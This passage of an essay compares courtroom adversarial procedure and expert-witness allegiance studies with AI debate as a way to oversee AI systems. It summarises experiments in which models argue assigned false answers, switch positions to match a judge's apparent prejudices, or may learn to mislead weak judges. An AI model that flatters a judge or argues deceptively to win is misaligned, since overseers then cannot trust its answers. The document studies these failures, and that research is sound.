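People may prefer a procedure even if it is not more accurate. Diamond and Zeisel report that in another study in *Procedural Justice*, students took part in a mock trial for business espionage, and both the participants and the observers preferred the adversarial version. Students in the United States and England also chose it over three alternatives with less partisan roles, as did students in France and Germany, who had not grown up with it.

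Thibaut and Walker then looked for what made the adversarial procedure appealing. Participants were more satisfied if there were two lawyers instead of one, if the lawyer was on the client's side, and if the client had chosen the lawyer. Each of these raised satisfaction by about the same amount. Observers cared only that there were two lawyers. This is a good reason for courts to keep partisan lawyers, since people who think a trial was fair may find it easier to accept losing. That reason doesn't apply to AI debate, where nobody needs to satisfy the losing debater. If the person judging a debate reacts as the observers did, the presence of two debaters could even make a bad verdict feel trustworthy.

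Guerra and colleagues ran their own experiment on what happens before a trial. In Lausanne, 234 participants played a medical malpractice game with a computer as the judge. A doctor could pay to be careful, which cut the chance of injuring the patient from 50% to 10%. If the case went to court, both sides spent money to win damages of 100 or avoid paying them. The side with the better case had a head start, so the other side had to outspend it by 20 in the adversarial version and by 70 in the inquisitorial one. The larger head start represented a judge who did more of the investigating.

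Each side spent an average of 53.1 under the adversarial rules and 40.6 under the inquisitorial ones. When the players could settle out of court, they did so in 51.0% of adversarial cases and 43.5% of inquisitorial ones. Both results fit the model, in which the adversarial rules make a trial more expensive and leave more room for a deal.

When settlement was impossible, doctors were careful 56.0% of the time under the inquisitorial rules and 44.6% under the adversarial ones. The gap was smaller when settlement was possible. Neither gap was still statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the cost of care.

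Careful doctors also won more often under the inquisitorial rules, but this is weak evidence that such courts are more accurate, because the researchers had given the better case a larger head start under those rules. That choice assumes that an investigating judge can tell which case is better. The useful lesson is that people have more reason to behave well before anyone sues if the right side is more likely to win. AI debate depends on a similar deterrent effect, since its designers hope that losing debates in training will teach a system to answer honestly.

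### AI systems that try to agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a contest with cooperation between AI systems. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that one of two models had answered correctly and the other incorrectly. In the debate format, each model defended its answer for up to five turns. In the cooperative format, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, which the researchers call the crux, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then read the exchange and chose an answer.

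The judge was right 62.1% of the time after cooperation, 57.0% after reading two separate arguments written without any exchange between the models, and 49.2% after debate. One of the two answers was always right, so the judge did no better after debate than by guessing, which would be right 50% of the time on average.

But cooperation did not always help. When Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers and varied the strength of the judge, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. The researchers think a strong judge can learn from opposing arguments, while a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed answer.

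There is little sign that the weak judges checked anything. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Sometimes the models had agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The cooperative score therefore mostly measures how often the better-informed model persuaded the other. A judge that knew which model in each pair was more accurate, and always copied its original answer, would have scored 64.6%.

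The experts in the Castro case did something similar when they met outside the courtroom and wrote a joint statement. That worked because they were willing to change their minds, and Jiang and colleagues likewise assume that their models broadly follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that cooperation and debate are similarly vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest, and they did not train any models with either format. Their results are a good reason to let honest advisers confer before a weak judge hears from them, but they provide much less evidence about systems that have been trained to win or that try to mislead.

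Their models also came from different companies and did not know exactly the same things, but the two sides in an AI debate are often copies of one model. If one copy knows from its training that a study is unreliable, so does the other. Mr. Right would then have much more than a clue, so this looks like an extreme form of Block and colleagues' correlated case, in which a contest did better than a neutral referee.

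Copies don't share everything, however. If one of them searches the web or runs an experiment and reports only part of the result, the other may be no better placed to discover the rest than Sally Clark's lawyers were. A copy's reasoning during the debate may also be hidden from its opponent. Unlike a human lawyer, the opponent can consider what it would have left out in the same position, which may be a useful clue. But identical debaters are likely to share blind spots, and the incentive to win won't bring out a flaw or fact that both overlook.

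## Does arguing for a side change what experts report?

The law students who played partisan lawyers for Lind and colleagues knew which facts they were keeping from the judge. An expert witness who slants a report may not realize it, and cross-examination is much less effective against a sincere witness than against a liar. People who design AI debates face a related problem when they decide whether to assign each debater a position or let it choose one.

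### Three kinds of partisan expert

Bernstein's *Expert Witnesses, Adversarial Bias, and the (Partial) Failure of the Daubert Revolution* gives three explanations for why experts tend to support the side that pays them. Some experts are hired guns who say whatever the lawyer needs. Others drift toward their client's position without noticing. The rest already held the opinion the lawyer wanted, and the lawyer hired them because of it.

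If the third explanation is right, a jury can be misled even when every expert is honest. The jury may not learn how many specialists hold each view, as in the American trial of Timmerbeil's imaginary patient Paul. In Bernstein's example, 42 of the country's 50 Picasso experts would call a painting genuine and eight would call it a fake, but each side can hire several who sincerely agree with it. Questioning them won't reveal the imbalance, because they all mean what they say. Bernstein argues in *The Unfinished Daubert Revolution* (2009) that when testimony rests purely on experience, such as identifying a perfume by its smell, cross-examination is unlikely to find a flaw unless the witness is deliberately lying.

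Records of real trials show that opposing experts disagree in the expected direction, but not why. In 2008, Daniel Murrie and colleagues compared the scores that opposing experts had given for psychopathy in 23 sexual violence trials in Texas. According to Short (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, the prosecution's experts gave higher scores, with an effect size *d* of 1.03. (This is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.)

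Selection alone could produce such a gap. Suppose ten psychologists assess the same man. Five are habitually severe and give him 28 points; the other five are lenient and give him 22. If the prosecution hires only severe psychologists and the defence only lenient ones, their experts will differ by six points even though nobody has changed a score to please a client. Lawyers may also drop experts whose findings disappoint them before the court hears from them. If a researcher instead assigned the psychologists to the two sides at random, each side would on average get the same mix, so a gap too large to be chance would have to come from something that happened after the assignment.

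### An experiment with a false client

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran that experiment in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a free course on two scoring tools in exchange for agreeing to come back and score offenders' files for pay. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 returned about three weeks later, believing they were working on a large legal case.

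Half the participants met for about 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to be working for the prosecution, and the other half with one who claimed to be working for the defence. A defence lawyer might say, to use an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, that not every sex offender really poses a high risk of reoffending. The lawyers also hinted at future paid work. The participants then earned up to $400 for scoring files of real past offenders, not knowing that everyone had the same files. Only four guessed that the job was a sham, and the researchers discarded their scores.

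One of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), requires a good deal of judgement. For example, the expert has to decide whether someone is glib or superficially charming. The other, the Static-99R, estimates the risk of reoffending mostly from facts such as the offender's age and criminal record.

On the PCL-R, the supposed prosecution experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the supposed defence experts, with effect sizes from 0.55 to 0.85. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.85 means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. The prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs,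 while ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%.

The Static-99R was more resistant. Its effect sizes ranged from 0.14 to 0.42, and *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports that the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four cases. This suggests that strict scoring rules help, but they cover only the score, and an expert still has to tell the court what it means. Chevalier and colleagues found that how experts reported and interpreted Static-99R scores varied with the side that usually hired them.

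Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every expert showed biased scoring. The experiment can't show how many did, because each expert worked for only one side. The gap between the sides would be three points if every expert had moved 1.5 points toward their client, or if half on each side had moved three points and the rest had not moved. The experiment also can't show which side drifted further from a neutral score, because it had no group working for a court.

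In two follow-up surveys, all the experts who replied agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought themselves relatively free of it, according to the researchers' project report on Grantome, a database of research grants. Public employees suspected private practitioners of bias, and older clinicians suspected younger ones. According to Pacific Standard, the experts held to this view of themselves even though the researchers had sent them the scores for comparison.

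These answers fit unconscious drift but don't prove it, because a hired gun would be unlikely to admit it in a survey. Bernstein similarly suggested in *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that some participants may have been trying to play the hired gun. Random assignment rules out selection by lawyers, but it doesn't show whether the experts knew they were favoring their side, or whether they did so for money or out of loyalty to a team.

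Short thinks experts favor the side that hired them more strongly in real cases, because they spend much longer with the lawyers and often see different material depending on which side they work for. This is plausible, but real experts may also have to defend their scores in court against an expert from the other side, which could discourage exaggeration.

### Where experts have room to differ

Later studies have found allegiance less consistently, and more often in what experts emphasise than in what they conclude. In 2016, McAuliff and Arter asked 100 experts on witness reliability to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl in a simulated abuse case. Some saw a sound interview and others saw one full of leading questions. The experts favoured their own side only when the interview was sound. When it was full of leading questions, experts on both sides planned to testify mostly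 about its faults. Palo Alto University's summary of the study reverses this result in its headline, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*.

Even with the better interview, working for one side did not significantly change how the experts rated the child's accuracy or the quality of the questioning, though it did change which aspects they planned to talk about. A jury could therefore hear two very different accounts from experts who would privately rate the interview about the same. McAuliff and Arter add that most real interviews are neither excellent nor terrible, so allegiance may be common in practice.

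Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, report a similar pattern from Germany. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an ambiguous allegation of child abuse for the defence, for the alleged victim's lawyer or for the court. Participants' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly by client, but those working for the defence picked out more evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer.

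The evidence for this contrast is weak. The client's effect on the choice of evidence was just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), the effect on the ratings just missed significance (*p* = 0.060), and the two effects were almost the same size. The participants had also read a letter setting out their client's view of the case, so the letter may have persuaded them without making them feel any loyalty to the client. In earlier studies, Sauerland and colleagues produced allegiance with such letters, but Arbiyah and colleagues used the same letters and did not.

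Otzipka and Volbert tested a method from intelligence work and found that it made no significant difference to the bias. The method has the expert list rival explanations, mark which evidence contradicts each one, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. Short also found no clear benefit from having students read a summary of an expert's duty to be impartial, though with only 38 participants the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

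Experts also choose their clients. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists about whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Most (68%) would work for either side or the court. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly on average than those who would work for anyone. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. An expert who already sympathizes with a client can therefore accept the job and then drift further toward the client's side.

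### Assigned sides and chosen sides

AI debaters are in some ways easier to study than experts. If both debaters are copies of one model, neither was picked for its opinions, as a lawyer might pick an expert. In most experiments, researchers tell one debater to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one. The second debater is somewhat like an expert paid to argue a side, but it is following an instruction instead of earning a fee.

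Whether advisers are assigned a side or choose their own has a large effect on how well a method appears to work. A judge who believes whatever a lone adviser says will be right 50% of the time if researchers make the adviser defend the wrong answer on half the questions. The same judge will be right 90% of the time if the adviser chooses its own answers and gets 90% of them right.

Experiments have usually made the first comparison. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and both human and AI judges were less accurate after consultancy than after debate. This partly reflects the design, since judges should do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong one, as they did on half of the consultancy questions.

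Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added open debate and open consultancy, in which the AI system picks its own side. It faces an opponent in debate but not in consultancy. Weak AI judges did slightly better after consultancy than after debate when the system picked the right answer, but much worse when it picked the wrong one.

Kenton and colleagues only prompted their models and did not train them to win. Fabien Roger, who coined the term "open consultancy", had included training. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confirmation bias* that Roger's version rewards the adviser according to the probability the evaluator gives that its answer is right. A model without this training usually picks the answer it would have given anyway, while a model rewarded for being believed has a reason to pick whatever the evaluator will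 believe.

### Measuring whether lying pays

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes measuring this incentive directly. The researchers run the same AI system twice on each question, telling it to defend the true answer in one run and a false answer in the other. They then compare how strongly the judge comes to believe the defended answer in each run. Murrie and colleagues could not have the same psychologist evaluate a case for both sides, because the psychologist would remember working for the first.

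Their measure, the agent score difference, is

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

where *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the system has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the system has argued for that. Suppose an honest adviser brings the judge to 80% and a dishonest one to 60%. The difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge who always backs the likelier answer would be wrong whenever the adviser lied, so with lies half the time the judge would be no more accurate than a coin toss. But the adviser would still earn more by telling the truth. If both advisers brought the judge to 80%, the difference would be zero and honesty would earn nothing extra.

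Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. Their results use a version of the score that runs from −2 to 2.

| What the judge saw | Score difference |
|---|---|
| No argument at all | 1.24 |
| One statement from one adviser | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

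Debate rewarded honesty most, and consultancy rewarded it far less than a single statement did. The researchers suspect that a back-and-forth with the judge gives a dishonest adviser more chances to manipulate. That may be right, but they also told consultants, and not debaters or advisers who made a single statement, that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct.

Debate is only modestly better than no argument at all. The judge's unaided score of 1.24 corresponds to an average probability of about 81% on the true answer, and its scores after debates in which both sides spoke at once correspond to about 85%. The problems were too easy to show how debate performs on questions beyond the judge's ability. Like the other studies of assigned sides, this one assumes that a model asked to play a liar behaves much like a model that has learned to lie.

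### Arguing against one's own beliefs

A model told to defend a wrong answer may think the answer is right, in which case it isn't lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to find out what models believed before making them argue. They asked four models 300 contentious questions, including moral dilemmas, several times in different words, and kept the 145 that each model answered consistently.

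Before each consultancy, and each debate in which the models spoke in turn, a model read a description of its judge and chose a side. The researchers wrote the descriptions to conflict with the model's own view. A model that valued duty over revenge, for example, might read that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes. The models often abandoned their own position for the one the judge seemed likely to hold, but rarely did so when they knew nothing about the judge. Expecting an opponent did not reliably prevent this. Two of the models switched more often before a debate than before a consultancy, and the other two did the opposite.

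All four models won more often when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But when another model compared individual arguments without being told which were sincere, it rated the insincere ones clearer and more relevant. The insincere arguments also cited more evidence.

A simpler explanation for the wins is that the judge, also a language model, may have shared most of the debaters' opinions, as models with similar training might. A debater defending its own belief would then usually have been defending the judge's too, and sincerity may have added little. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge chose the same position on a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it, and Carro and colleagues infer that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. The questions have no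 agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the winning side was right.

The study by Carro and colleagues also doesn't test for the kind of drift that Murrie and colleagues found. That would require giving a model a side, letting it prepare a case, and then asking it in private what it now believes, but Carro and colleagues measured beliefs only beforehand.

### What a debater is paid for

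In training, reward pushes an AI debater to favor its side, as fees, career concerns and team loyalty can push an expert. This doesn't require the debater to feel loyal. Murrie's experts received the same pay whatever scores they gave, but a short meeting and a hint of future work were still enough to make the two groups' scores differ. A debater's reward depends entirely on the verdict, and training repeats that pressure over far more debates than any expert has cases.

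Debaters and expert witnesses also have different incentives. In court, the client pays the expert but someone else decides the case, so a partisan expert tends to favor the client. A debater's reward depends only on the judge. If it can choose its side, it has a reason to adopt the judge's prejudices, as Carro's models did without any training in debate. Assigning sides removes that choice but guarantees that one debater argues for the wrong answer every time.

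Under either arrangement, judges may reward true answers on average but not on every question. Suppose the true answer scores higher on 90 questions out of 100, but the false answer scores higher on the other ten because the judge has a firm misconception about them. The average score difference could look excellent even though training taught the debater to lie about those ten. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest that future tests look at a method's worst scores as well as its average.

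## Can non-experts tell which side is right?

Training can make a debater honest only if the debate judge usually sides with the honest debater. In 1901, Learned Hand thought jurors could not tell which side was right when experts disagreed about science, but he had no experimental evidence. Psychologists have since run experiments in which mock jurors watch experts contradict each other, and AI researchers have tested both people and weaker AI models as debate judges.

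Most mock trials have no known right verdict, so psychologists change one thing at a time and compare the verdicts. Swapping sound research for flawed research should change the verdicts, but they should stay roughly the same when a famous university replaces a modest one.

### What an opposing expert does to jurors

The US Supreme Court set the modern federal test for scientific evidence in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), and it counted on opposing experts to help protect juries from bad science. For that to work, jurors have to react differently to good and bad research. A juror who distrusts every expert will reject good science along with bad.

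One experiment tested this by giving jurors a written transcript of a criminal trial. The defence expert's research was sound in some versions and flawed in others. Some versions had no prosecution expert, some had one who did not criticise the defence expert's methods, and some had one who did. Jurors convicted more often when a prosecution expert testified, regardless of whether the defence expert's research was sound or whether the prosecution expert had criticised it. The only hint that jurors could tell good research from bad was that those who read the criticism rated a sound study above one without a control group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

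Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, ran three more studies to find out why opposing experts had failed as a safeguard. The studies used a sexual harassment trial, research on how suggestible children are, and a murder trial. An ordinary opposing expert again made jurors more sceptical of all the experts without making them better judges of the research. Levett also tried several changes to the safeguard, but none clearly worked.

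Scepticism about both experts doesn't affect the two sides equally. If jurors discount both, they probably reach about the same view as they would have with no experts. That hurts whichever side needed its expert, which in the criminal trial was the defence. A debate judge who trusts neither debater would likewise fall back on the prior belief that the debate was meant to correct.

Another experiment was somewhat more encouraging. In it, 155 mock jurors considered a sexual assault trial in which a forensic witness made invalid claims about matching hairs. A defence expert who explained the limits of such evidence produced more acquittals, while instructions from the trial judge had no effect. But because the hair evidence was invalid, jurors who had become sceptical of everyone would also have been right to reject it, so the result can't show whether jurors understood the criticism.

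All of this assumes that someone calls an opposing expert. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, a researcher in this field asks whether lawyers know enough about good science to recognize when they need one. Sally Clark's trial suggests that they sometimes don't, since neither side called a statistician.

### Credentials and fees

Jurors who can't evaluate the science may judge the scientist instead. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 mock jurors an hour-long video of a trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. Everyone agreed that he had been exposed to PCBs, and the only question was whether they had caused his cancer.

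The researchers varied the credentials and language of the worker's expert. In some versions he had degrees from famous universities and 45 articles on cancer, and in others he came from obscure colleges and had published much less. He gave the same evidence either in plain words, saying for example that PCBs caused liver disease in animals, or in jargon, listing conditions such as "hepatomegaly". The company's expert always had excellent credentials and used jargon.

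| Testimony | Credentials | Found for the worker | Average estimate that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Strong | 91% | 96% |
| Complex | Modest | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Strong | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | Modest | 83% | 70% |

Better credentials made the same evidence much more convincing when the testimony was complex, but gave no advantage when it was plain. The expert with modest credentials did somewhat better with plain testimony, though that difference could be due to chance. Each version had only 12 to 16 jurors, so the exact verdict percentages mean little. The jurors' estimates of whether PCBs caused the cancer are better evidence, because they contain more information than a yes-or-no verdict.

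The jurors also answered ten true-or-false questions about the trial. They averaged 7.3 correct, which Cooper and colleagues consider very good, although guessing would average 5. So the jurors had taken in at least some of what the experts said. But they still had to decide what the testimony proved, and the experts' credentials were easier to use for that than the testimony itself.

*Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) reports three further experiments, on how an expert's pay affects jurors. Mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who charged high fees and testified often, and the effect was strongest when the testimony was hard to follow. Distrusting such experts is a somewhat sensible shortcut, because experts' opinions do drift toward the side that hires them. But a high fee is evidence only of a motive to slant the testimony. An expensive expert may still be right, and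 the cheaper expert on the other side also has a motive to slant theirs.

These shortcuts help debate judges even less, because two copies of one AI system don't differ in credentials or pay. A judge who can't follow the arguments may instead favor the debater who writes more clearly or sounds more certain.

### Adversaries who both know the answer

Mock trials about PCBs can show that jurors use shortcuts, but not how often they get the answer wrong. To measure that, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used maths problems instead of a courtroom setting. Students had a minute to answer each problem, which had two possible answers. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank. Before each problem, the researchers picked two students to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned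 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every listener who answered incorrectly. The other expert's gains and losses were reversed.

This setup is very close to AI debate. The game was zero-sum, both experts knew the truth, and either could lie. The listeners knew that one expert was trying to help them and the other to mislead them, but not which was which. Each problem had new experts, so none could build a reputation.

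In the simplest version, each expert said only "a" or "b". Listeners with high maths scores earned an average of 19 cents a problem, and those with lower scores earned 7 cents. (Someone who answered every problem and got 60% right would average 10 cents.) Without experts, students with high scores earned 16 cents and those with lower scores earned 9 cents, so the contest did not help the students who most needed it.

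In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) had already used these experiments, on 324 students, to ask whether a contest helps listeners overall. According to the abstract, competition alone improved decisions, but the detailed results show that the improvement came from cases in which both experts gave the true answer. Listeners assumed that two adversaries who agreed were probably right, and this assumption was usually correct. Agreement between AI debaters is weaker evidence, since both may settle on whichever answer seems likely to convince the judge.

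Listeners did better when the experts could exchange reasons. Each expert had three chances to explain an answer or attack the other's explanation, and the listeners then read a transcript. The weaker students now earned 27 cents a problem, or 24 cents when experts had to pay a dollar for each turn. Boudreau and McCubbins say that reasons closed the gap between weaker and stronger students, because the difference was no longer statistically significant. This seems too generous, since the gap when experts had to pay was still 11 cents, compared with 12 cents in the simplest version, and it lost significance only because the estimate was less precise. The benefit was that both groups earned much more than before.

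That benefit came almost entirely from easy problems. The researchers called a problem hard if fewer than half the students could solve it unaided.

| What listeners received | Earnings on easy problems | Earnings on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 cents | 2 cents |
| Answers only | 25 cents | 13 cents |
| Answers and reasons | 45 cents | 12 cents |
| Answers only, with a $15 fine for lying | 53 cents | 40 cents |

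(A statistical model produced these averages, which is why one is slightly more than the 50 cents a student could earn.)

Hearing the experts' reasons brought listeners close to perfect accuracy on easy problems but didn't help them on hard ones. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the explanations on hard problems were too difficult to follow, or that the experts just called each other liars. This is evidence against the hope that arguments can help judges answer questions well beyond what they could work out alone. It fits OpenAI's physics debates, where very capable judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered.

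Fines worked much better. Even a $1 fine raised earnings on hard problems to 36 cents, although an expert could make up to $5.50 by misleading everyone. But the researchers could fine liars only because they knew the correct answers, and people who need AI debate don't know them.

### Quoting a text the judge cannot see

The first experiments on using AI debate to help judges gave mixed results, largely because they differed in what the judge could see. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about long texts. A year later, Michael and colleagues used similar questions but let only the debaters read the text, and debate worked better than consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong AI models helped weaker judges in the same setup. A broader study that year by Kenton and colleagues included mathematics,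 coding and logic tasks with nothing hidden from the judge. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

When only the debaters can read the text, the judge starts with almost no information, so a single relevant quotation can decide the question. The neural network that judged handwritten digits from a few pixels was in much the same position. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. They infer that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence, with little improvement in how well judges assessed it.

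Khan and colleagues' most surprising result was that judges became more accurate when debaters were selected for being more persuasive. Judges' trust in the quotations may also explain this. If judges know that quotations are genuine, a debater can persuade them by finding a strong one, and the text usually contains stronger quotations for the true answer. Milgrom and Roberts's model of litigation shares this strength, but it also shares the limitation that a genuine document can still be hard to interpret.

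### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps when no information is hidden from the judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. A stronger AI model, the proposer, answered each problem and argued for its answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, the judge, received the problem, the answer and the arguments, and labelled the answer right or wrong. In the comparison condition, an open consultancy, the proposer argued alone.

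Each judge's score, called macro-F1, was the average of how well they recognised right answers and how well they recognised wrong ones. Simple accuracy would have been misleading. If 90 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 90% accurate but catches no mistakes. That judge's macro-F1 is only about 0.47 out of 1.

Debate helped in three of the five pairings they tried.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked the answer in consultancy | Judge checked the answer in debate |
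|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Chance could easily explain the last two results, and the first fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. In the pairings where debate helped, the gain came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong answers, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. For training, approving fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

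Elasky and colleagues found two conditions for success. One was that the critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the problem and the answer. In the two failed pairings, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge or less than one point better, so the judge had little or nothing to gain from the critic's input.

The judge also had to treat the critic's remarks as claims to check. In the successful pairings, a critic might say that a program fails on a particular input, and the judge would work through that input. In the failed ones, the judge tended to report that the two models disagreed and then choose between them. The last two columns of the table show how often judges did some of their own checking when they reached the right verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so far less often once a critic had commented.

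Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and five pairings are too few to rule out other explanations. The judges in the successful pairings scored within three points of their critics, as they would have if they had copied the critic every time. Their written reasoning suggests that they did check, but it is hard to be certain how much the checking contributed.

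The models' replies to each other made no measurable difference, which fits poorly with the idea of a contest. Verdicts after a full debate matched verdicts after the opening statements 94% to 99% of the time. The benefit came from a single independent opinion by a critic who was free to agree, which is closer to a court-appointed expert reviewing a report than to an expert hired to attack it. The replies might still matter in training, which the researchers did not test.

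### People who start with the wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell which side is right. Several of them had earlier studied whether AI debaters argue better for what they believe. For this study, they recruited 507 people, divided them among five versions of the experiment, and wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about.

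One topic was supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks these aircraft never existed is likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief like this. Each participant chose one of two statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

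Before the debate, 41.3% of people chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Among people who instead questioned a single AI consultant, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, though they became more confident.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right answers about 9% of the time. Final accuracy was nine percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, but chance could also produce that difference in groups this small.

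In another part of the experiment, people read a debate before discussing it in a group, and 63.0% of them were right before the discussion began. Among these people and the first group combined, about 61% were right after reading a debate, which would be very unlikely if they were guessing. Debate seems to help people on these questions, but almost four in ten still got the answer wrong.

The judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. When they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% of their judgments were correct. A training system could therefore ignore hesitant verdicts, though debaters would then have a reason to make judges overconfident.

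Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related statement that the debate had not covered, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. These participants were right 58.4% of the time. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people had revised their general belief, but the figure is not significantly better than guessing.

AI judges were less consistent. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so debate could do little to help them and could still mislead them.

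The researchers also told AI judges to adopt a true or a false general belief. With these beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but made little overall difference to Claude Sonnet 4's. When Claude started from a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate and rose from 11% to 21% after a consultancy. The judges were told both to stay in character and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so some may have acted stubborn because they interpreted the instructions as calling for it.

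Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is moderate. That would explain why GPT-5.2 gained while Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too similar to the debaters, and the smallest models did not. It fits the human results less well, because people were presumably further from the debaters than most of the AI judges were. They call the idea tentative, and their other explanation seems better: debate helps most when the judge learns something new from it, and people knew less about these topics than the models did.

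### Panels, votes and discussion

Courts usually have several jurors decide a case, and a panel might also correct the mistakes of individual debate judges. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining people's answers into group votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the second was the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

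The researchers calculated these votes from answers they already had, and no panel met to vote. Weighting by confidence seems to have changed the result in only about two of the 72 groups. The overall accuracy is roughly what one would expect from combining independent opinions. If three people are each right 61% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 66% of the time.

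Accuracy did not improve when groups of two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. When people discussed it with two AI models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance. Carol Ernst's jurors deliberated for ten and a half hours, so a real jury may do better than these short sessions suggest.

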